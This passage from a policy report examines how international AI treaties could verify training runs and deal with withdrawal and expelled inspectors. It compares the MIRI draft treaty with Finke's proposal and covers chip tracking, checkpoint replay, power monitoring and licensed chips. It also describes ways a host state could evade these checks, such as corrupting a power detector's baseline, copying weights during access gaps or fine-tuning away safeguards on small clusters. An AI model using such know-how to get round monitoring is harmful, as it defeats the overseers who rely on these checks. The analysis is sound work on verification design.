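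More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement. On 15 December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time, and cancelled its earlier finding. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it had examined at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong.

Two weeks after the board's announcement, Congress shortened the period from three years to two. The shorter deadline therefore cannot explain the 2022 agreement by itself, although the Senate had passed a bill containing it in June 2021 and China knew it might become law. The deadline matters more as a reason for China to keep giving the board access. If the board found at the end of 2026 that China had shut it out again, the first trading bans would follow in 2028.

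The board did not reverse its finding in 2023 or 2024. In May 2025, two Republican members of Congress asked the SEC to remove 25 Chinese companies from American exchanges for alleged links to China's military, a reason unrelated to their audits. About 280 Chinese companies, worth roughly $1.1 trillion, were listed in the United States at the time. If China came to expect these companies to lose their listings anyway, it would have less reason to keep admitting inspectors.

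The United States also nearly endangered its own access that month, when the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The 2022 agreement was with the board, so abolishing it might have forced the two countries to negotiate again. The provision did not survive in the Senate.

### Would the same method work for security?

The audit case suited the method unusually well. One government controlled the benefit, and no other state could block its withdrawal. Companies that wanted to keep their listings could press Beijing to admit the inspectors. China had little to gain from secrecy about most of these companies, so *G* was small.

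China probably reduced *G* further by removing some of the more sensitive companies. Two weeks before it signed, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and the insurer China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The inspectors got full access to the auditors of the companies that remained. A government could do the same in a security agreement by moving its secret work to sites the agreement doesn't cover, but in that case the inspectors would care most about the work that had been moved.

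A weapons laboratory has no foreign shareholders who would lose money if inspectors were turned away, and its director may want them gone. Secrecy can also be worth far more than a stock-market listing. The method is more promising for a company that depends on foreign customers, investors or suppliers. Suppliers' rights to take back nuclear equipment and proposals to make AI chips stop working without a renewed licence rest on the same idea.

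### The price of a hard exit

A treaty's exit clause also affects this calculation. Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that if a state leaves by the rules, the other parties cannot take it to the treaty's tribunal or apply the treaty's sanctions to it. An easier exit therefore means a lower *p*.

If strict terms give a party more to lose by expelling inspectors, they also make joining less attractive. Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. A government that can leave if an agreement turns out badly will risk joining, and may accept deeper commitments than it otherwise would. But its partners then have reason to fear that it will leave as soon as compliance becomes inconvenient, so they invest less in the agreement.

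To see how often states leave treaties, Helfer built a database from the records of the UN, the International Labour Organization and the Council of Europe. It covers exits that states gave notice of between 1945 and 2004, from treaties among three or more states. He found 1,547 exits and 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Since 1975, a state had left such a treaty once every ten days on average. The exits were concentrated in a few agreements. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member this way.

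These figures show that leaving a treaty is normal, but they reveal little about inspections. Helfer left out treaties between two states, such as New START's predecessors, and those without an exit clause. He also counted every exit equally, whether a government was abandoning an arms control treaty or replacing an old labour convention with a newer one. The data do not test his argument that easy exit attracts members, because they do not show which states would have joined if leaving had been harder.

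In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), political scientist Barbara Koremenos examines a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. She reports that 70 percent let a party withdraw and 19 percent let it temporarily set aside some duties. Only 13 agreements had no end date and allowed neither. She argues that details such as notice periods keep states from abusing this flexibility.

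Negotiators seem to adjust the terms of exit to the problem they face. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports that notice periods are longer where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. Where governments fear that their own or their partners' preferences will change, treaties more often make members wait some years before they can give notice at all.

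The NPT, an arms control treaty, requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, analysed notice periods in 86 agreements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calculates that four months would fall at only the 28th percentile of that group, so most of the agreements require longer notice than the NPT. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that a long notice period may encourage states to join, because each state knows that it can leave eventually and that its partners cannot leave suddenly.

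None of this research shows that changing a clause would change how states behave. Negotiators choose the clause to suit the problem and the likely members, so a treaty with easy exit may have many members because its subject was uncontroversial. The studies also do not measure whether inspectors kept their access.

### Does an easy exit reduce secret cheating?

Supporters of easy exit also argue that a state with a lawful way out has less need to cheat. Helfer describes a permissive exit clause as a safety valve for governments that would otherwise become habitual violators. A state that leaves must announce it, which gives the others time to react that they would not have after a secret violation. Similarly, Finke argues that a signatory to an AI agreement is more likely to violate it if left with too little sovereignty.

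States have also left organisations when they had no right to. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. All returned within a few years, accepted that they had only stopped participating for a time, and often paid part of their missed dues. Helfer takes this as a sign that forbidding withdrawal may not be the best way to keep states cooperating. It could equally show the value of a strict rule, since the organisations never had to admit that their members had left.

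The nuclear record is a better reply to the safety-valve argument. North Korea and Iraq could both have left the NPT on three months' notice, but both stayed in and hid nuclear work. Membership gave them cover and access to civilian nuclear help, while a notice of withdrawal would have alarmed their enemies. A lawful exit reduces cheating only if the state dislikes cheating more than the close scrutiny that would follow its notice.

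Easy exit may also attract states that are less serious about complying, which Helfer notes a restrictive clause discourages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten countries can build a dangerous technology. Easy terms bring in all ten, but three leave when it suits them, while strict terms bring in only seven, which all stay. Both agreements end with seven members, but under easy terms inspectors have spent some years inside the other three and know what they possessed when they left. That knowledge is a reason to prefer easy terms, provided that inspectors can take a last inventory and that the three did not join mainly for the benefits.

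If a treaty let states leave its limits easily but not its inspections, they would keep much of the insurance that persuades governments to join. Some would still refuse, and negotiators would have to decide whether the agreement was worth having without them.

Inspectors with a legal right to remain would still need some way to enforce it. Treaties that expressly bar one party from leaving are rare. Helfer's example is the 1934 treaty on the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay, under which the lease continues until both governments agree to end it or the United States abandons the base. Cuba has wanted the Americans out for more than sixty years, but it would have to fight the United States to remove them. No inspectorate has that protection.

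## What must an auditor see of a training run, and how fast does lost access matter?

An auditor needs to know how many AI chips a developer has and what work they are doing, and needs copies of the model saved during training. Losing this access for a few hours can matter on a large cluster, because a hundred thousand modern chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in about 29 days. A developer could therefore finish a very large training run well within the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal.

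### What a training run leaves behind

An AI model is essentially a large set of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. Chips process a batch of data, measure the model's errors, adjust the weights slightly and repeat this many thousands of times. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work.

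| Evidence | What it can help to verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their serial numbers | The most computation the site can perform | What the chips are doing |
| Power and network records | When the chips were busy, and roughly with what kind of work | Which model they worked on |
| Code and settings | The training method and the planned size of the run | Whether the developer ran this code |
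| Data records | Whether the declared data broke a rule | Whether the developer also used other data |
| Checkpoints | That the declared code and data produced this model | Whether other chips trained another model |
| Logs and test results | How the run progressed and what the model could do | Whether the developer edited the logs or tested a different model |

Auditors can estimate the size of a run from the code and data. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

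FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the power records show that the chips worked for twice as long as that requires, the developer has something to explain.

The developer holds most of this evidence, so auditors need a way to detect later changes. They can ask for a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that records and signs hashes of the data, settings and model during training, although the prototype handles only simple tasks on tables and images. Auditors who are expelled keep the hashes they have already received, but these are useful only if the developer later hands over the files, because nobody can reconstruct a file from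 its hash.

### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the auditor's task into four claims:

1. The developer did the work it declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The developer's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The developer has no hidden data centres.

A developer that wants to cheat will target the claim that auditors check least well. Code, data and checkpoints mainly support the first two claims. Power and network records support the third, and chip tracking supports the fourth.

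In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart estimate that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research before they are ready. They add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An early agreement would therefore depend heavily on visits, which a host can easily stop.

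### Counting chips

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because a developer may be able to spread one training run across many sites. Inspectors would check serial numbers against an inventory and rely on seals and cameras between visits.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors would have to go owner by owner to trace chips that have already been sold.

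### Re-running part of the training

Auditors can test a declared run by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer gives them a hash of each checkpoint. The auditors later pick a random stretch of the run, and the developer supplies its starting checkpoint, code and data. A cluster that both sides trust reruns that stretch, and the auditors compare the result with the next checkpoint.

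Suppose the run has 1,000 equal segments and the developer has faked 100 of them. If the auditors rerun 30 chosen at random, they have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one fake. That is only 3 percent of the run, but if the full run took 10²⁶ FLOP, repeating that share would still occupy 1,000 chips for almost three months, so auditors with a small cluster need to start checking while the run is under way.

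Auditors also need the run's recorded starting point. Two honest runs from different random weights end in different and equally valid models, so auditors cannot check a model by training another from scratch (*SciCheck*, 2026). Even from the same checkpoint, rounding differences between chips can change the result slightly. Exact replay would be difficult for developers in systems optimised for speed (*OVIG*, 2026). *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) accepts small numerical differences rather than requiring an exact match. A developer might exploit that tolerance or, as Baker and colleagues warn, fake results it never computed, so auditors would need further tests. Re-running the declared training also does not detect work the developer left undeclared.

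### Monitoring cables and power

Auditors can look for undeclared work by monitoring what enters and leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes to auditors, who can later demand the original data for checks in a secure facility. Optical splitters let the host see everything the auditors receive. With 3,200 random checks, auditors would have a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreported one record in a thousand.

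Nobody has built the device yet, though its designers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. Even with the device, the host could train a forbidden model inside the data centre. The device is meant to stop the host from secretly sending the results out by cable, and auditors would need guards or cameras to stop someone from carrying them out on a drive.

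Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction on cables. The host could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. This restriction would stay in place after the auditors left, until the host changed the cables.

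Power use can also help show whether a chip is training a model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current of a chip doing permitted work, such as answering questions, and then flagged any current that looked different. In tests on a single NVIDIA chip, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

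The method is most vulnerable during the first recording, when auditors record permitted work to set the alarm threshold. If the host secretly trains a model during that time, the monitor can end up treating training as normal. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training, without causing any false alarms. Auditors therefore need secure access during the first recording, because good access later may not reveal that the recording was corrupt. Kimpson used a small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, so it is uncertain how well the method would work across a large data centre.

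### Putting the monitor inside the chip

A chip could keep its own signed record of the code and data it ran. This would give auditors the most detailed view, but they would have to trust a chip that the host controls. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

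Chips could also require permission to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews proposals that would let a large run start only after every party had signed it cryptographically. Under another scheme, chips would slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. A host that expelled the auditors would then lose the use of its chips without the auditors having to persuade anyone to impose a penalty.

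This would come closer to physically non-revocable access than anything in the nuclear cases, provided the host could not tamper with the chips. But whoever issued the licences could also disable a rival's AI industry. Some designs therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown, which would make abuse harder but could let an ally of the host block a shutdown.

### Talking to staff

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Large training projects involve many people. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Some of the people involved in a hidden run might report it, or contradict one another when auditors asked about it. A government could instead use a small team that it vetted and kept under surveillance, and it may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

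### How fast can a developer finish?

The time a run takes depends on the number of chips, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (roughly an NVIDIA H100), running at 40 percent of top speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Dividing 10²⁴ by this rate gives 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. The table repeats the calculation for other clusters.

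| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

These times would be shorter with faster chips and longer if chips broke down. For comparison, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips.

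With 100,000 chips, a developer could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so it could finish three in a 90-day notice period, or twelve in a one-year notice period without auditors. If diplomats took about 60 days to respond, as they did to North Korea's notice in 1993, the developer could finish two. The IAEA's detection goals, which range from a month to a year, would also be too slow.

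The developer can also choose when to expel the auditors. If it waits until a 29-day run is 80 percent complete, it needs only about six more days to finish. A government that learned of the expulsion the day it happened would have less than a week to act.

### How long a gap can auditors tolerate?

An agreement could set the longest acceptable gap in access by how much computation a developer might hide in it. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and auditors are willing to leave a tenth of that, 10²⁴ FLOP, unexplained. A cluster of 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, while one of 1,000 chips would need 29 days. Giving both sites a week to repair a broken sensor would be needlessly strict for the smaller cluster and too loose for the larger one, which could perform more than twice the full limit in that time.

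Auditors can sometimes reconstruct what happened during a gap in a training run, which inspectors could not do with the fuel that North Korea removed from its reactor in 1994. If the developer kept the checkpoints, code and data, returning auditors can repeat parts of the missing work and confirm that it produced the declared model. Repeating the work cannot show that the other chips stood idle. Auditors would need power readings from the gap to show that, so the sensors should keep recording to sealed storage even when the connection fails.

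### What outsiders can see after an expulsion

| Method | What ends when auditors leave | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Checks at the site | The last inventory, and manufacturers' records of new deliveries |
| Re-running the training | Access to new checkpoints and data | Earlier results, hashes, and any files stored abroad |
| Network monitoring | Hashes of new traffic | Hashes of earlier traffic |
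| Power sensors on the chips | Detailed readings | Rough estimates of the site's total power use |
| Records made by the chips | New records, if the host can block them | Signed records that have already reached the auditors |
| Interviews | Meetings with staff | Whistleblowers and intelligence sources |

Auditors already know where a declared data centre is, so satellites can show them whether it still gives off heat and whether the host is expanding it. Finding a second, hidden site is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Such a site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

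Power records also become less useful at smaller sites. An electricity company can see a steady demand of 10 megawatts, but a factory or cryptocurrency mine can have the same pattern. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as 100 chips. A host could also generate its own electricity or refuse to share the records.

Supply records put an upper limit on the size of a hidden site. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is still enough for several very large clusters, although a host would struggle to gather so many in one place unnoticed.

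None of these sources can show what the chips are computing. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 100,000 chips use about 100 megawatts. If satellites and power records showed a site using that much for 29 days, its chips might have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP or spent the month answering customers' questions. Outsiders could estimate the most computation the site could have done, but they would need access to learn what the computation was for.

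### Why model weights are harder to control than uranium

Nuclear inspectors can check a stock of uranium by adding what arrived, subtracting what left and measuring what remains. This does not work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Auditors who find the model where it should be may still not know whether someone has taken a copy. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

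Nobody can reliably recall copies of a model's weights. A developer can delete a model in front of auditors, but cannot prove that it has deleted the last copy. A hash identifies only exact copies, because a little more training changes the weights and therefore the hash. If auditors lose access to a data centre for a day, the host can copy the model in that time, and restoring their access will not undo the copying.

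Baker and colleagues focus on chips because they take up space, need power and are much easier to count than files. But chips have many more legitimate uses than nuclear weapons material does, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, so a country has good reasons to own many of them. Auditors therefore have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same machines.

The best chance to control weights is before anyone copies them. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping them in well-secured data centres and watching those sites closely. MIRI's *Summary* of their work says that monitoring every copy of a model in use would be difficult, but might be possible if developers kept the weights secure in a few places. Auditors would then need access from the moment training produces a model worth stealing.

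### Later training and small clusters

A developer that already has a capable model can train it further on new data, perhaps to add a skill or remove a safeguard. This can take far less computation than the original run. A hundred chips could finish 10²² FLOP of further training in three days. A host could copy its model, leave its large data centre idle while foreign satellites watched it, and do the training in a space the size of a shipping container.

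Research on small clusters can also reduce the computation that later runs need. If, for illustration, better methods halved the requirement every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in a month, instead of the 100,000 needed now. Satellites might miss a site only slightly smaller than this cluster's. Developers are also learning to train across several sites with slow connections between them, so they may not need even one site of that size.

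Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as computing needs fall, searching for hidden sites will be the first method to fail. Tracking chips from the factory should work for longer, because inspectors can follow each chip. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a host that deliberately hides a data centre might conceal one much larger than 10,000 chips.

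An agreement could lower its limits in response, but auditors would then have to enter many more ordinary businesses and universities. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid this intrusion. They doubt that any fixed limit on computation can hold indefinitely, and suggest using verification to track the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against their capabilities. Access to large data centres would be most valuable in the early years of such an agreement, when a dangerous training run would still need a site too big to hide.

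## How do proposed AI treaties deal with withdrawal and expelled inspectors?

The most detailed draft treaty on AI would let a party leave on 12 months' notice, but would require it to give up its large clusters of AI chips during that time. The draft has no specific rule for a party that expels inspectors before the 12 months are over. The other parties would have to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, by sabotaging or destroying the chips. Another proposal recommends four months' notice and would not require a departing state to give up anything. Researchers wrote both proposals, and no government has adopted either.

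### Diplomacy so far

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to let each other verify anything. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said it would meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and open a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents. If one government reports no incidents, the other cannot tell whether there were none or they went unreported by choice.

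Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what these would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

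Other governments have gone further on verification. On 21 September, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who launched the call with Norway's prime minister, would prefer a body like the IAEA, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. By late October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed what appears to be the same call. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*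 reports that the UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a larger UN conference in May 2027.

### What the MIRI draft would require

In November 2025 MIRI, which also produced Scher and Thiergart's work on verification, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades.

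| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The party reports it in advance, and inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Under the draft's limits, nobody could use the same methods to train a model equal to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft also restricts research, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

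Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared sites and submit a list of the chips. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Smaller clusters could stay outside the system. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at 40 percent of top speed, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

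American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve each monitored run in writing. The treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, could examine all the code and data and order a run paused.

Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site. The developer would have to give the inspectorate checkpoints on request, so after an expulsion the inspectorate would have only those it had already requested. A better rule would require the developer to send an encrypted copy of every checkpoint abroad as the run progressed, with a third party holding the key.

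Inspecting suspect sites is a bigger problem. The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which it takes a vote to stop an inspection and the accused state has no say. The draft instead requires consensus to start one, including the accused state's consent if it sits on the Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The accused state would also have to approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to do much of the checking, which would make the inspectors less important but leave smaller countries dependent on the two powers.

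### Leaving under the MIRI draft

The withdrawal clause copies the NPT's wording. A party may leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the inspectorate 12 months' notice but, unlike under the NPT, need not state what the events were.

During those 12 months the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. It must either send its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Council has approved or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties.

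Goldschmidt's survival clause for nuclear safeguards would let a state leave the NPT and keep its plants, with inspectors still in them, whereas under the MIRI draft the chips would be gone after withdrawal, so little would be left to inspect. This makes sense for AI because a large cluster can complete a dangerous run so quickly that later inspections might come too late. However, the state could keep hidden copies of its models, and its researchers would still know how to train new ones.

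A country that left lawfully could lose much of its chip industry, because the draft's definition of advanced chips includes everything made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That covers many chips for phones and cars as well as AI. A government that wanted to leave because a rival was cheating would first have to give up its chips while the rival kept cheating. It would probably keep them and break the agreement instead.

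The draft also doesn't make withdrawal conditional on removing the chips. If a state gave notice, refused all cooperation and waited 12 months, it would have broken its obligations but could still argue that it had left the treaty. Drafters could prevent this by letting withdrawal take effect only once inspectors had certified the removal, with a panel to decide whether any refusal to certify was unreasonable.

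### What if inspectors are expelled on the first day?

Suppose a country with 100,000 H100-class chips gives notice of withdrawal and expels the inspectors on the same day. The expulsion breaches the treaty because the duty to cooperate lasts throughout the notice period. The table uses the training speed calculated earlier, 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and assumes that the country had already prepared its code and data.

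| Time since expulsion | What happens under the proposals | Computation completed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | The country passes MIRI's limit | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 36 hours | MIRI's deadline for acknowledging a complaint | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 5 days | MIRI's deadline for explaining | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4 months | Withdrawal takes effect under Finke's proposal | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 12 months | Withdrawal takes effect under MIRI's draft | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

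By the time the country had to explain itself, it could have done 17 times as much computation as the treaty allows in a single run. The Executive Council could then demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions, but only by consensus. If the country was China or the United States, it could veto the decision.

To deal with a deadlock, the draft allows any party to take "protective actions" without the Council's approval. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. The party must have credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence in breach of the main rules, or is about to. Except in an emergency, the party should first try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop when the danger has passed. The other parties promise not to retaliate. A state that has left the agreement can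 still face these actions.

Expelling inspectors does not by itself count as evidence under the draft. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, but after an expulsion it may be impossible to show that training is happening. Drafters could extend the presumption to any large cluster that inspectors could not enter. This would be dangerous if the presumption justified an air strike, since a storm or a visa dispute might have kept the inspectors out. It would be safer for a refusal to trigger an order to switch off the cluster. Outsiders could partly check compliance from the cluster's heat and power use.

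Protective actions might deter a small country. They are much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and under the draft each is supposed to accept an attack without retaliating. Their legality is also doubtful, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and many governments believe that right doesn't apply until an attack is imminent or, for some of them, until it has begun. A state that never joined the treaty would also not have agreed to these actions or to refrain from retaliating.

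Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes left the IAEA unable to monitor Iran's most highly enriched uranium. They also cite Security Council Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. That resolution imposed sanctions on North Korea but did not authorise force.

The paper acknowledges that a country with working chips might break out too fast for others to stop it. It estimates that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, but rejects that option because it would also end the safe use of existing AI. The draft gives a departing state the whole 12 months to remove its clusters and sets no earlier deadline for switching them off. A compromise would be to require the state to switch them off within a day of giving notice, with inspectors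 watching.

### The case for four months' notice

Finke assumes a similar limit on training but a weaker agreement. In this scenario, NATO's members and China have signed, some less advanced countries have not, and no signatory can shut down another's chips. A government that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation.

Finke imagines that a signatory might want to leave because a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre. The signatories would need to be free of the limit before that country catches up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt site would take 12. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice.

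The four-month notice period is a month longer than the NPT's three months, which Finke's appendix wrongly gives as six. It is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements Finke compares it with. That comparison does not show whether four months would suit AI, because Finke derived the figure from construction times alone.

| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
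| Notice | 12 months | Four months |
| Condition of leaving | Give up or disable chip clusters | None beyond extraordinary events |
| Response to a dangerous outsider | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Signatories can leave and stay ahead |

MIRI's one-year notice period gives the remaining parties time to disarm the one that is leaving, while Finke's four months let a party leave before an outsider overtakes it. The choice depends on whether the members could stop an outsider. A quick exit is needed only if they could not, because a year's notice would then keep the states that had complied bound by the treaty while the outsider advanced. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause entirely if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

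Finke bases the preference for having no exit partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The treaty is weak evidence for an agreement that nobody can leave, because it allowed exit after a minimum term, on two years' notice, and Japan used that option.

Omitting a withdrawal clause might also not stop a state from leaving. Finke thinks a non-signatory's sudden progress could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention. But that argument applies only to unforeseen changes, so it would be much harder to use if negotiators had discussed Finke's scenario and recorded it.

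Finke does not discuss inspectors. Under a four-month notice period, a state that expelled them at once could complete four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before it could lawfully start any. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Finke surveys, keeps a state bound if it is in an armed conflict when its notice expires, until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could similarly keep a state bound until it had readmitted inspectors and they had completed a final inventory. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, so the rule is untested on the states for which it would matter most.

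### Chips that need several parties' approval

A technical penalty could work faster than any of these responses. In one paragraph, Scher and colleagues mention chip licences, shut-off devices, and data centres in third countries as possibilities, but they left all three out of their draft.

Under a licensing scheme, factories would build a lock into every new AI chip. The chip would work for a set time or number of operations, then stop or slow down unless it received a new licence digitally signed by several governments. If a country expelled inspectors, the other governments would not sign new licences for its chips.

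The length of the licence would determine how much harm the country could do before its chips stopped working. If it expelled the inspectors just after renewing a 30-day licence, 100,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP. A one-day licence would still allow about 3.5 × 10²⁴. To stay within MIRI's limit, the licence for a cluster of that size would have to expire in about seven hours, whereas a licence for 1,000 chips could last four weeks. With short licences, however, a broken connection or a failed licence server could leave hospitals, banks and other users without working chips within the same day.

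The number of signatures matters as much. Suppose five governments issue licences: the host, its ally, its rival, the rival's ally, and a neutral country.

| Signatures needed | What happens after the host expels inspectors |
|---|---|
| 2 | The host and its ally can keep the chips running |
| 3 | The neutral country decides |
| 4 | The rival and its ally can stop the chips, even if the neutral country disagrees |
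| 5 | Any one government can stop the chips at any time |

Requiring three signatures would be the fairest of these rules, but it would expose the neutral country to intense pressure from both sides. If four or five were required, the rival could threaten to withhold its signature in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, even if no inspectors had been expelled.

Tamper-resistant locks and remote licensing for chips are not ready. Scher and colleagues think that such methods are available or would need only "a little technological investment", but elsewhere in the same report they list both among the things governments should start to develop, and describe remote checks on chips as being at an early stage. They also warn that owners could avoid new controls on existing chips by refusing to update the software. The millions of chips already in use would therefore stay unlocked until they wore out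 or inspectors collected them.

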